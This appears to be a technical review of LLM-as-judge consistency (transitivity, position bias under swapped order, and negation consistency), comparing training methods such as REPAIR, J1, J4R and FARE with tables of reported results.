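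When a judge is perfectly transitive and its choices don't depend on which text is shown first, merge sort returns the judge's own ranking, including its mistakes. If the judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, the sorted list does too.

Cycles can make the sorted list less accurate than the judge, but the loss may be small. If a judge compares three texts and gets each pair right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, its verdicts form a cycle in 19% of cases. Merge sort then contradicts one of the three verdicts, and which one depends on the order in which the texts arrive. Over all cases, the sorted list puts 74% of pairs in the right order, one percentage point less than the judge. The loss may be larger for longer lists, because merge sort infers the order of more pairs.

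Liu and colleagues first tried PairS with five untuned models to sort the SummEval summaries by coherence. PairS can also average the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair, which doubles the computation.

| Judge | Human agreement | s_tran(5) | PairS | PairS, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 95.1% | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6% | 92.8% | 33.9 | 38.0 |
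| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 82.5% | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 91.0% | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8% | 96.2% | 38.9 | 41.3 |

The table gives little support to the claim in its caption that models with better transitivity perform better with PairS. Mistral-7B had the second-highest transitivity but produced the worst ranking, and GPT-3.5-turbo ranked the summaries better than Mistral despite having by far the lowest transitivity. Across the five models, the one-order PairS results have a correlation of 0.98 with human agreement and 0.03 with transitivity. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and some link with human agreement is unavoidable because both scores use the same human ratings.

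Liu and colleagues base that claim on a comparison of Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5-turbo but was 10.3 points more transitive, and its ranking was better by 0.4 points, or by 1.7 when PairS used both orders. Transitivity may well have helped, but the gain in ranking quality was small next to the gain in transitivity, and the two models differ in many other ways.

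The judges trained on search passages give a cleaner comparison because they started as the same model. With PairS, the untuned Llama scored 18.7, the copy trained on perturbed data scored 58.1, and the copy trained on repaired data scored 61.0. Training without the repair therefore produced 39.4 of the 42.3 points gained, while agreement with GPT-3.5-turbo's labels rose from 57.2% to 74.7%.

The last 2.9 points are the best evidence that consistency itself is useful. The two trained copies agreed with the labels almost equally often, at 74.7% and 75.0%, but the more consistent one sorted the passages better. Part of that improvement came from the repaired data also making the judge less sensitive to order. When PairS averaged both orders, which removes some of this advantage, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points. Each PairS score averages 100 sorts, but all of them used the same trained judges,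 so repeating the training could give a somewhat different gap.

### When do cycles matter less?

A program that only needs the best item can still work despite many cycles. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a study of judges that compare several answers to the same prompt, counts prompts on which the judge's preferences contain a cycle separately from prompts on which no answer beats all the others, because a cycle may involve only weak answers. If each verdict among five answers were a coin flip, one answer would beat all the others 31% of the time, but the full set would be free of cycles only 12% of the time. A judge could therefore have a poor s_tran(5) and still pick a clear winner fairly often.

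More comparisons can also make a ranking more stable without making the judge more transitive. In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, rankings from separate runs agreed more closely as the number of comparisons grew, but the expected rate of cycles stayed the same. Whether to retrain a judge or pay for more comparisons depends partly on how often the judge will be used, because training is a one-time expense, while extra comparisons add to the cost of ranking every list.

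Another option is to replace the sorting algorithm. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) treats each verdict as noisy evidence and chooses the next pair to compare based on the results so far. It looks only for the top few documents, and it asks about each pair once, with the two documents in random order. Wisznia and colleagues had left open whether algorithms that don't assume transitivity have a practical advantage. If they do, a more transitive judge is less useful to anyone who can use such an algorithm.

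Wang and colleagues reduce transitivity violations without further training by combining the judge's probabilities from both orders of each pair. A fair test of repaired training data would compare a judge trained on it with an untuned judge with and without this kind of correction.

### Have newer models repeated the result?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the REPAIR or ELSPR experiment on newer models. Both studies trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. ELSPR supports REPAIR's general idea that cleaner comparisons make a more transitive judge, but it isn't a replication because its method, data and measure are all different.

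*FairJudge* comes closest among newer work on training judges. It trains models from Qwen3-VL, a more recent Alibaba family that handles both text and images, in three stages. The judge first learns from worked examples with explicit grading criteria. It then learns to prefer sound judgements to ones swayed by length, position or formatting. In the last stage, it writes several judgements of the same material, and training reinforces those that earn the most reward.

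*FairJudge* measures whether a judge's scores agree with its direct comparisons. A judge that gives one answer 8 points and another 6 should also prefer the first when it compares them directly. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the share of consistent cases rose from 60.6% to 65.5%. The study reports no measure of cycles, and it compares only two answers at a time, too few to form a cycle.

If a judge's comparisons always matched its scores, they would be transitive, because numerical order is transitive. A judge whose comparisons match its scores only 65.5% of the time is far from meeting that condition.

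*FairJudge* calls the reward in its last stage a consistency reward, but the formula checks a comparison against reference scores in the training data, not against the judge's own scores. It therefore rewards correct verdicts, and a judge that becomes more accurate in both modes will also contradict itself less. Rewarding correctness may explain why agreement with people rose more than it did with REPAIR or ELSPR. On a test set with human labels, the full version of FairJudge scored 76.8%, compared with 74.5% without the last stage and 69.6% for the original model.

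Other recent papers are further from a replication. *PreResQ-R1* (2025) adds a training reward that penalises inconsistent orderings of three items, but its task is rating image quality. *Voting with the Graph* trains a chatbot rather than a judge. *Who can we trust?* cites the REPAIR result as earlier work, then estimates how reliable several judges are and combines their verdicts.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a program that checks a few of a model's answers about US states against the facts, then uses transitivity to adjust related answers. For most models, one round was enough to make the set of answers consistent. But simple LoRA training on facts did not easily make the model itself fully consistent and accurate. The task concerns facts, not preferences, but the result suggests that training on consistent data won't necessarily make a model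 fully consistent.

Newer judges may also have less to gain. Without extra training, Phi-3-medium scored 96.2% on transitivity when it compared SummEval summaries, and Gemma-2-9B scored 94.8%, so they could improve by only about four or five points. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Phi-3 models are consistent because Microsoft trained them on synthetic text, which is cleaner and contains fewer contradictions. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, some developers may already get part of REPAIR's benefit from their ordinary training data.

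## Does training on both orders remove position bias?

Training on both orders makes a judge less sensitive to position but doesn't remove the bias. Much of the improvement comes from training on preference data at all, even with each pair in only one order. Methods that link the two orders during training reduce the bias further, but with the best of those below, a judge still changed its verdict on about a fifth of hard pairs when the texts were swapped.

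### Why swapping should work

Swap augmentation adds each training comparison a second time with the two texts in the other order. If people preferred summary X to summary Y, the right answer is A in the prompt that shows X as option A, and B in the prompt that shows X as option B. Position therefore doesn't predict the right answer. A judge that always answers A gets half the examples wrong, and it can only do better by using the content of the texts. Zhu, Wang and Wang used the technique under this name in JudgeLM (2023).

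An alternative is to show each pair once, in a random order, which requires half as many training examples. With 10,000 comparisons, the better text will usually come first in 49% to 51% of them, so position still predicts almost nothing. Showing both orders makes the balance exact, and it also stops the judge from memorising that the answer to a particular pair is A.

Neither option forces a judge to give matching answers in the two orders, because fine-tuning treats the two prompts as separate examples. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two texts is better and gives whichever comes first a 51% chance of being better. The ideal answer is 50%, so training has almost nothing left to correct. But a program that takes the more probable answer will pick the first text in both orders, so on every pair like this the verdict will change when the texts are swapped.

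### What swapping added in practice

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of swapping the answer order. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge on about 268,000 existing preference examples and 8,504 new ones in which the worse answer looked appealing but contained a serious error. They included every pairwise comparison in both orders, then trained another judge without the swapped copies.

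| Test set | Pairs | Accuracy, no swaps | Accuracy, with swaps | Same verdict in both orders, no swaps | Same verdict in both orders, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 419 | 76.4% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 221 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 2,354 | 78.7% | 80.5% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

Swapping improved accuracy on all three test sets, but Park and colleagues found no significant gain in order consistency. With swapping, the judge was consistent on about 14 more pairs on LLMBar, about seven fewer on HHH and almost the same number on MT-Bench. The gain in accuracy came mainly from pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. On LLMBar, it was right on about 80% of those pairs when trained without swapping and 84% when trained with it. Swapping also doubled the number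 of training comparisons, which may explain the improvement in accuracy.

The 8,504 new examples improved order consistency more than swapping did. Averaged over the three test sets, the untuned model gave the same verdict in both orders on 64.9% of pairs, a judge trained on the existing data on 79.5%, and a judge trained on both sets of data on 89.0%. The new examples taught the judge to notice errors and did not address position. A judge that can detect a clear difference between two texts is less likely to rely on their order.

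REPAIR's results fit this pattern. In Liu and colleagues' first run on summaries, the untuned Llama judge had an s_comm of 70.2%. Training it on the perturbed data raised this to 88.4%, and training it on the repaired data instead raised it to 91.2%. The perturbed data seem to contain each pair in only one order, so 18.2 of the 21 points came without swapping. Swapping may not explain all of the remaining 2.8 points, because the repaired data also had fewer contradictory labels.

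### Rewarding a judge for both verdicts

With reinforcement learning, a judge's reward can depend on its verdicts on a pair of answers in both orders. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges this way on 22,000 pairs in which the better answer was known. About 5,000 pairs came from maths problems, where the worse answer had the wrong result. The rest came from ordinary chatbot requests. For these, a model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version, so the answer was plausible but addressed the wrong question.

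The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge answers the same prompt several times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. Each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

A reward for correct verdicts does little to discourage position bias on pairs that a judge can't tell apart. A judge that always picks the first text is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its average reward is one half, the same as for random guessing. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tried a stricter reward, given only when the judge is right in both orders. Always picking the first text then gets no reward, while random guessing gets it a quarter of the time.

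They compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs with objectively right answers, and on JudgeBench, which has 350 harder ones. Average accuracy in the table is the mean across the two orders.

| Training | PPE: average accuracy | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: verdict changed | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
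| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, stricter reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE, adding the second order made no difference to how often the verdict changed. On JudgeBench it seemed to help, but the difference was only 18 pairs. The stricter reward clearly reduced the share of changed verdicts on PPE, by 8.1 points.

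This didn't make the judge more accurate when it judged each pair only once. Average accuracy on PPE was 58.8% with the ordinary reward and 58.3% with the stricter one. The judge was right in both orders more often because it became consistent on pairs where its answer used to change with the order, and it was correct on about six in ten of them. Some position bias remained. On JudgeBench, the judge trained with the stricter reward was right on 52.3% of pairs in one order and 64.6% in the other.

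Results for EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method, show why counting changed verdicts is not enough to assess a judge. Its 8-billion-parameter version changed its verdict on 25.7% of PPE pairs, fewer than any judge in the table. But it was right in both orders on only 37.3% of pairs. That is about half of the pairs where it kept its verdict, which is no better than chance.

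### Pooling the two orders

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge called J4R (Judge for Reasoning). They kept the ordinary reward for correct verdicts but changed what each verdict is compared with during training.

When ordinary GRPO trains on swapped data, the two orders of a pair form separate groups. If the judge always picks the first text, all its verdicts are right in one group and all are wrong in the other. Every verdict then earns its group's average reward, so the judge learns nothing from the pair that would reduce its bias. The stricter reward in *J1* doesn't help here, because every verdict earns zero.

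The alternative, EIS-GRPO (EIS stands for equivalent initial state), also compares each verdict with those from the other order. The judge writes 32 judgements of each pair, 16 per order. If a judgement earns reward R, its learning signal is

(R − m_both)/s_both + (R − m_own)/s_own

where m is the average reward and s is the standard deviation, first for all 32 judgements and then for the 16 in the same order. A positive signal makes a judgement more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the judge always picks the first text, the second term is zero, but the first is +1 for right verdicts and −1 for wrong ones.

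A less extreme case shows how the terms work together. Suppose the judge is right 12 times out of 16 when the better text comes first, but only 4 times out of 16 when it comes second. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the signals are:

| Signal | Better text first, right | Better text first, wrong | Better text second, right | Better text second, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
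| Pooled group only | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| EIS-GRPO (sum of both) | +1.58 | −2.73 | +2.73 | −1.58 |

EIS-GRPO reinforces right verdicts most strongly when they go against the bias, and penalises wrong verdicts most strongly in the order where the judge usually succeeds. Using a pooled group alone reinforces all right verdicts equally, including the rare ones in the harder order. Xu, Zhou and colleagues blame this for the pooled version's poor results.

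They trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and logic questions. They then tested it on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs.

| Training | Relative training time | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: same verdict | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench: same verdict |
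|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| One order, balanced labels | 1 | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Both orders, separate groups | 2 | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Both orders, pooled group only | 1 | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| EIS-GRPO | 1 | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

EIS-GRPO did better than plain swapping on every measure in half the training time. Plain swapping matched that time when the judge wrote 16 judgements per prompt instead of 32, but its order consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench then fell to 71.6%, below that of the judge trained on one order.

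The exact size of EIS-GRPO's advantage over plain swapping is uncertain. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of judgements per pair, order consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 74.9% with 16 judgements, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. The dip at 24 and the eight-point jump at 32 have no obvious explanation, so part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. EIS-GRPO's lead over plain swapping on the same test was only 2.6 points.

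As in *J1*, most of the improvement disappears if the judge is asked only once. If each changed verdict counts as half right and every output contained a verdict, EIS-GRPO raised average accuracy on JudgeBench from 64.7% to 66.3%, and on ReasoningJudgeBench from 53.4% to 54.8%. These gains are about 1.5 points, compared with more than seven points in the table.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was about as consistent as J4R on ReasoningJudgeBench, where it gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of pairs. But GPT-4.1 was right in both orders on 60% of pairs, compared with 45% for J4R.

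### Does more training data have the same effect?

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples, a third of them pairwise comparisons. For each example, the judge wrote four judgements, and the researchers fine-tuned it on one that reached the right answer. They report that order consistency rose with the amount of training data and emerged only at large scale, both in training the 8-billion-parameter FARE and in an earlier run that started from a different model.

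Two runs can't show that the quantity of data was the cause. As training went on, the judge also received more updates and became more accurate, and a more accurate judge has fewer near-ties where position can change its choice.

A more targeted learning signal may also achieve much of this with far less data. On JudgeBench, J4R was right in both orders on 56.9% of pairs after training on about 10,000 pairs, and FARE-8B on 55.7% after training on 2.5 million examples of various kinds. FARE-8B did better on ReasoningJudgeBench, with 51.1% to J4R's 45.0%. The comparison is rough because the two judges started from different models, and J4R's had already been trained as a judge.

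### Asking twice and averaging

A program can run the judge on each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, without any training. The combined verdict is the same whichever order comes first, so its s_comm is 1 by construction.

Averaging the judgements from both orders also cancels most of a steady position bias. Suppose a judge with no bias would give text A a 62% chance of beating text B, but its bias multiplies the odds of whichever text comes first by 2.7. It then gives A an 82% chance when A comes first and a 38% chance when B does. The verdict changes with the order, but the average is 60%, close to the unbiased figure.

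This works less well if the judge outputs only a letter, because opposite verdicts then produce a tie. The J1 judge trained on both orders with the ordinary reward would tie on 37% of PPE pairs. Breaking those ties at random gives the same expected accuracy as running the judge once. The second run is still useful for finding the verdicts that depend on the order.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders can improve results, as it did for all five untuned judges in Liu and colleagues' sorting test. It also narrowed the lead of the judge trained on repaired search data, so asking twice can provide part of the benefit of training on those data.

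Whether training takes less computation than asking twice depends on how many comparisons the judge makes. One pass through J4R's training pairs requires about 320,000 written judgements, plus the computation to update the model. Sorting 100 documents by merge sort takes about 660 comparisons, so asking twice would add 320,000 judgements after about 485 lists. Asking twice and averaging the answers therefore takes less computation for a one-off evaluation, while training makes more sense for a search engine that sorts thousands of lists a day.

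Asking the judge a second time is more practical if it can answer without first writing out its reasoning, because a short answer takes little compute. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found that FARE-8B was right in both orders on 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs when it gave only a verdict, compared with 55.7% when it wrote out its reasoning. For the 20-billion-parameter version, giving only a verdict lowered the score from 64.3% to 62.0%.

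Repeating the question in the same order reduces random variation but doesn't cancel position bias. J4R was right in both orders on 56.9% of JudgeBench pairs with one judgement per order, and on 62.0% with a majority vote of four, so some of its remaining inconsistency was probably random.

### Scoring each text alone

A pointwise judge, which scores one text at a time, is order-consistent because each prompt contains only one text. A program then compares the scores and picks the text with the higher one. The verdicts are also transitive, and they are negation-consistent if the program treats the lower-scoring text as the worse one. All of this holds only if each text keeps the same score, so the program has to save the scores or turn off randomness in the judge's output.

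Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs. They put the two answers in each pair into separate prompts and had the judge score each answer from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The judge received a reward if the better answer got the higher score, so nobody had to decide what the correct scores were.

The table compares these judges with pairwise ones on PPE Correctness. The 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge in the table was trained with the stricter reward. For pointwise judges, average accuracy counts a tie as half right.

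| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict changed or scores tied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8 billion parameters | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Pointwise, 8 billion parameters | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise, 70 billion parameters | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| Pointwise, 70 billion parameters | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

The pointwise judges look much better in the first column because scoring texts separately gave definite verdicts in many cases where the pairwise verdict changed with the order of the texts. On average, though, they are about as accurate as the pairwise judges.

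Pointwise judges were worse than pairwise judges at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. With one score per answer, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge matched people's choices 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Ties count as wrong, which probably explains much of the gap. Averaging 32 scores per answer makes ties rare and raised the pointwise judge's accuracy to 65.1%. A pairwise judge that took a majority vote of 32 verdicts reached 67.0%.

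A pointwise judge also can't use one text as a reference point for the other. Xu, Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes its task harder, and cite evidence that people find it easier to compare two things than to score them separately. When Whitehouse and colleagues had a judge score both answers in the same prompt, its scores for the better and worse answers were further apart than the pointwise judge's. But when a judge sees both answers, their order can again influence it.

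The pairwise reward is the same whether the judge scores two answers 6.1 and 6.0 or 9 and 1, so the judge doesn't learn what any particular score means. Its scores can rank answers to the same question, but an answer that scores 8 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 7 on another.

In return, pointwise judging needs fewer prompts for long lists. Scoring 100 documents once takes 100 prompts, far fewer than merge sort with a pairwise judge. Even scoring each document 32 times takes 3,200 prompts, fewer than comparing every pair once.

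## Does a model need training on reversed questions?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, judges got better at answering "which is worse?" only when their training data included that question. Training on "which is better?" alone made them more transitive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but slightly less likely to reverse their answer when the question was reversed. It is less clear whether training on "which is worse?" taught the judges to reverse comparisons in general or only to respond to that phrase.

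### One word apart

The negation consistency score, s_neg, compares a judge's answers to two prompts that differ by one word. For summaries, Liu and colleagues asked "Which summary candidate has better coherence?" and "Which summary candidate has worse coherence?" For search results they replaced "more relevant" with "less relevant", and for events in a story they replaced "later" with "earlier".

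"Worse" is the converse of "better", so A is worse than B exactly when B is better than A. "Not better" is the negation of "better", and it is also true when A and B are equally good. Unless ties are impossible, a prompt that says "not better" therefore tests something different from one that says "worse".

Ties can make a sound judge look inconsistent. If two events in a story happen at the same time, "no" is the right answer to both "does the first happen later?" and "does the first happen earlier?", but s_neg counts the two answers as a contradiction. If the judge has to answer A or B and guesses each time between two equal texts, it will contradict itself half the time. "No" can also be the right answer to both questions with other pairs of opposites. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) replaced "approve" with "oppose", then tried rewriting the whole question, and notes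 that neither change gives an exact logical opposite.

### What a score below 50% means

Across ten untuned models and three tasks, s_neg ranged from 39.4% to 91.1%. Llama-3-8B scored 48.9% on summaries, so it gave the same letter for the original and reversed questions slightly more than half the time. Phi-3-mini scored 39.4% on documents, so in 60.6% of cases it chose the same document as both more relevant and less relevant.

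That is too low for random guessing alone, so Phi-3-mini must have tended to repeat its answer letter, either because it overlooked the changed word or because of position bias.

A judge can score near 50% without guessing. For example, a judge might always answer "which is better?" correctly but always answer B to "which is worse?". Its two answers would then differ only when the better text comes first, which is half the time if the program shows each pair in both orders. Swapping the texts under the "worse" question would reveal this bias, because the judge would pick a different text every time. Liu and colleagues already had the answers needed for this check, but they report order consistency only for "which is better?".

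A low score also doesn't mean that a model always fails on reversed questions. Phi-3-mini scored 75.1% on summaries, almost twice its score on documents. With chain-of-thought prompting, where it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 43.0% on summaries and 80.5% on documents. Over all ten models and three tasks, this prompting raised s_neg in 14 cases and lowered it in 16, so it isn't a dependable fix.

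### What training changed

Adding a reversed question for each of REPAIR's comparisons doubled the training set. The table shows s_neg for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after training.

| Training data | Summaries, first run | Summaries, second run | Search passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| Perturbed | 61.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Repaired | 60.8% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| Repaired, with reversed questions | 87.9% | 84.5% | 85.5% |

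The extra volume of data doesn't explain the jump. In the second run, Liu and colleagues cut both repaired sets to the size of the perturbed one, so reversed questions would have made up roughly half of the set that included them. Training on that set still gave an s_neg 22.8 points higher than training on repaired data alone.

After this training, reversing the question made the judge contradict itself only slightly more often than swapping the texts did. In the first run on summaries, the judge failed to reverse its answer 12.1% of the time when the question was reversed, and changed its verdict on 9.5% of pairs when the texts were swapped. On search passages, the figures were 14.5% and 13.8%. Many of the remaining contradictions may therefore be close calls, where any change to the prompt could change the verdict, though Liu and colleagues don't report whether the same pairs failed both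 tests.

Other scores changed little. In the first run, adding reversed questions lowered order consistency by 0.7 points and lowered transitivity and human agreement by less than half a point each. On search passages, transitivity fell by 1.1 points, agreement with the labels fell by 0.1 and order consistency rose by 0.3.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions may have distracted the model and made it forget some of what it had learned. The evidence is weak, because all of these changes are smaller than the untuned model's variation between the two runs on summaries. The largest drop, from 88.9% to 86.2% in order consistency, came in the second run, where reversed questions replaced about half the ordinary ones. Fewer ordinary examples could explain that drop without any forgetting.

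### Why training on "better" wasn't enough

When every training prompt asks which text is better, a judge can get every answer right without reading the question, so training gives it no reason to distinguish "better" from "worse". This could explain why s_neg fell by two or three points while the other consistency scores rose. But the trained judges still reversed their answers about 61% of the time when asked which text was worse, so they still responded to the word.

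Liu and colleagues connect the problem to the reversal curse, a failure in models trained on facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in *The Reversal Curse*, where they fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked who directed it. The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but 0% of the time when the name came first. The training data also included facts about other invented people in both orders, but this didn't help.

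Later work suggests that a model needs training in the same direction as the questions people will ask it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse facts at zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

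Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in. With one such method, accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities was 86.4%, but it fell to 0% when the training never required the model to fill in the name. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. If judges learn similarly, training on "worse" questions might add a second skill without connecting it to the first.

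The comparison with judges has limits. Berglund and colleagues' models had to recall a fact from training, whereas a judge has both texts in its prompt. Those models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Reversed training also generalized better in judges. Seeing other people's facts in both orders didn't help GPT-3 with a new person, but reversed questions about the training summaries taught Llama a way of answering that also helped with summaries it had never seen.

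Comparisons between invented things are a closer parallel. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) trained a Gemini model on 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", then tested whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to "glon are more dangerous than femp". The model did better when the statements were in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. Adding rephrased and reversed versions to the training data greatly improved its results. But the added data included reversals of the same statements used in the test, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to reverse new ones.

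Models can fail even when the information is in the prompt. Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, told models that "x has part y" would mean "y has a part called x", the converse of its usual meaning. Every model did worse than it did with the usual meaning, and GPT-4 scored far below chance. Qi and colleagues suspect that larger models rely more on familiar patterns. Their task is harder than answering "which is worse?", because the model has to override ordinary English.

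### Did the judge learn to reverse, or learn one phrase?

The training and test questions seem to have used the same reversed wording. Liu and colleagues give one set of prompt templates for the trained judges and report no results with the reversed question worded differently. GPT-4-turbo wrote ten paraphrases of the comparison prompt, but they used these only to study untuned models. The 87.9% score could therefore come from a general ability to reverse a comparison, or from a narrow rule to print the other letter when a particular phrase appears.

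The wording of a question can make a large difference to accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about what follows from a statement, with chain-of-thought reasoning turned off where possible. Average accuracy was 52.3% when the question said "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it said "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Part of the gap may come from ambiguity, because "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like an invitation to agree. Opus answered yes to 66.4% of the "not" questions, compared with 10.0% of the others.

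Models can handle a reversal that uses the word "not" more consistently than one that doesn't. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reversed statements from psychological questionnaires, either by adding a word such as "not" or by rephrasing them without one. All 15 models were less consistent with the rephrased statements, and ten scored close to chance or below it on negation overall. The "not" was in the statement, where its meaning was clearer than in a question, and the question stayed the same. These were older models, but the contrast shows that success with one kind of reversal doesn't guarantee success with another.

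Extra training examples may also not carry over to unfamiliar cases. Shu and colleagues cite work by García-Ferrero and colleagues in which fine-tuning on negated sentences did not significantly improve models' understanding of negation. Hasan and colleagues describe the same work more favourably, as an improvement that didn't fully solve the problem. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), adding inferences to the training data failed completely when the test used new knowledge structures, but training a model to reason before answering helped.

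A direct test would be to train one judge with "which is worse?" and another without it, then ask both which summary is weaker, which is less good and which an editor should reject. If the first judge scored about 88% on these new questions too, it would probably have learned to reverse comparisons. If it scored no better than the second judge, it would have learned only that wording. The second judge is necessary because some wordings are easier than others even without that training.

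The test should also record how often each judge gives each answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) asked models whether using something would be wise, then tried three reversed wordings, such as whether using it would be a mistake. Seven models kept the same leaning for or against action under all three. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered no to every version, so their apparent leaning flipped with each reversed wording because of a fixed preference for "no" rather than difficulty with one phrase.

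Mistakes in the labels can look like mistakes by the judge. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether equivalent prompts get equivalent verdicts, included a question about whether a response contained factual errors. "Yes" was a bad sign there and a good sign in the matching prompt, but the scoring expected the same answer to both, so judges that answered both correctly counted as inconsistent. Every judge had almost the same failure rate, which hinted at the mistake. A similar mistake in training data would do more damage. If a program changed "better" to "worse" in a question but kept the old answer, the judge would learn to ignore the change.

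### Getting the answer without training

A program that needs the worse of two texts can ask the model which is better and take the other one. This way s_neg always equals 1, without training or extra prompts. But it can't correct a wrong verdict, and it doesn't help when users write their own questions or when the natural question is already negative, such as which answer contains more errors.

A more general method is to find contradictions among a model's answers and correct them. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tried this without training on sets of logically related questions, and raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 points across 17 models. Before the correction, the most consistent model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of sets. The sets contained almost four questions on average. If a set counts as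 consistent only when every answer is right, a model with that accuracy whose mistakes were independent would be consistent on about 49% of sets. In that case, much of the inconsistency could come from ordinary errors, which training on reversed questions wouldn't necessarily fix.

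## What can raise a consistency score without better judgement?

A judge that ignores the texts can get a perfect transitivity score, and so can a judge that only counts words. An ordinary judge's scores can also move by dozens of points when researchers change how they count ties, which texts they use or how they read the judge's answers. Each of these effects shows up in some other measurement, so researchers can catch them by reporting more than one score.

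### Always picking the first text

A judge that answers A to every question gets an s_tran of 1. Liu and colleagues always show the lower-numbered item first when they calculate this score, so every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. The judge's fault shows up in the other two scores, which are both 0.

Showing each pair in a random order also exposes the judge, because the arrows then point in random directions. On sets of five, s_tran falls from 100% to 11.7%, the level expected from coin flips.

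Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders may not help. If the judge always gives the first text a 90% chance of being better, each text's average is exactly 50%. Liu and colleagues' procedure counts an exact 50% as a win for the lower-numbered item, so s_tran returns to 1. Breaking exact ties at random can avoid this.

The measure in ELSPR has a different weakness. ELSPR treats a verdict that changes when the two texts swap places as a tie, and it leaves out groups made up only of ties. A judge that always picks the first text therefore has 0% of its answers in cyclic groups, the best possible result. If that judge compares seven answers and has one real preference, for the seventh answer over the first, all seven still form one group, but the group now contains a clear win, so the share of answers in cyclic groups rises to 100%.

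| Measure on seven answers | Best possible | Always picks the first text | Same, with one real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_tran(5), fixed order | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| s_tran(5), random order (average) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Inconsistent triples, with changed verdicts as ties | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Answers in cyclic groups | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Structural entropy | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| s_comm | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

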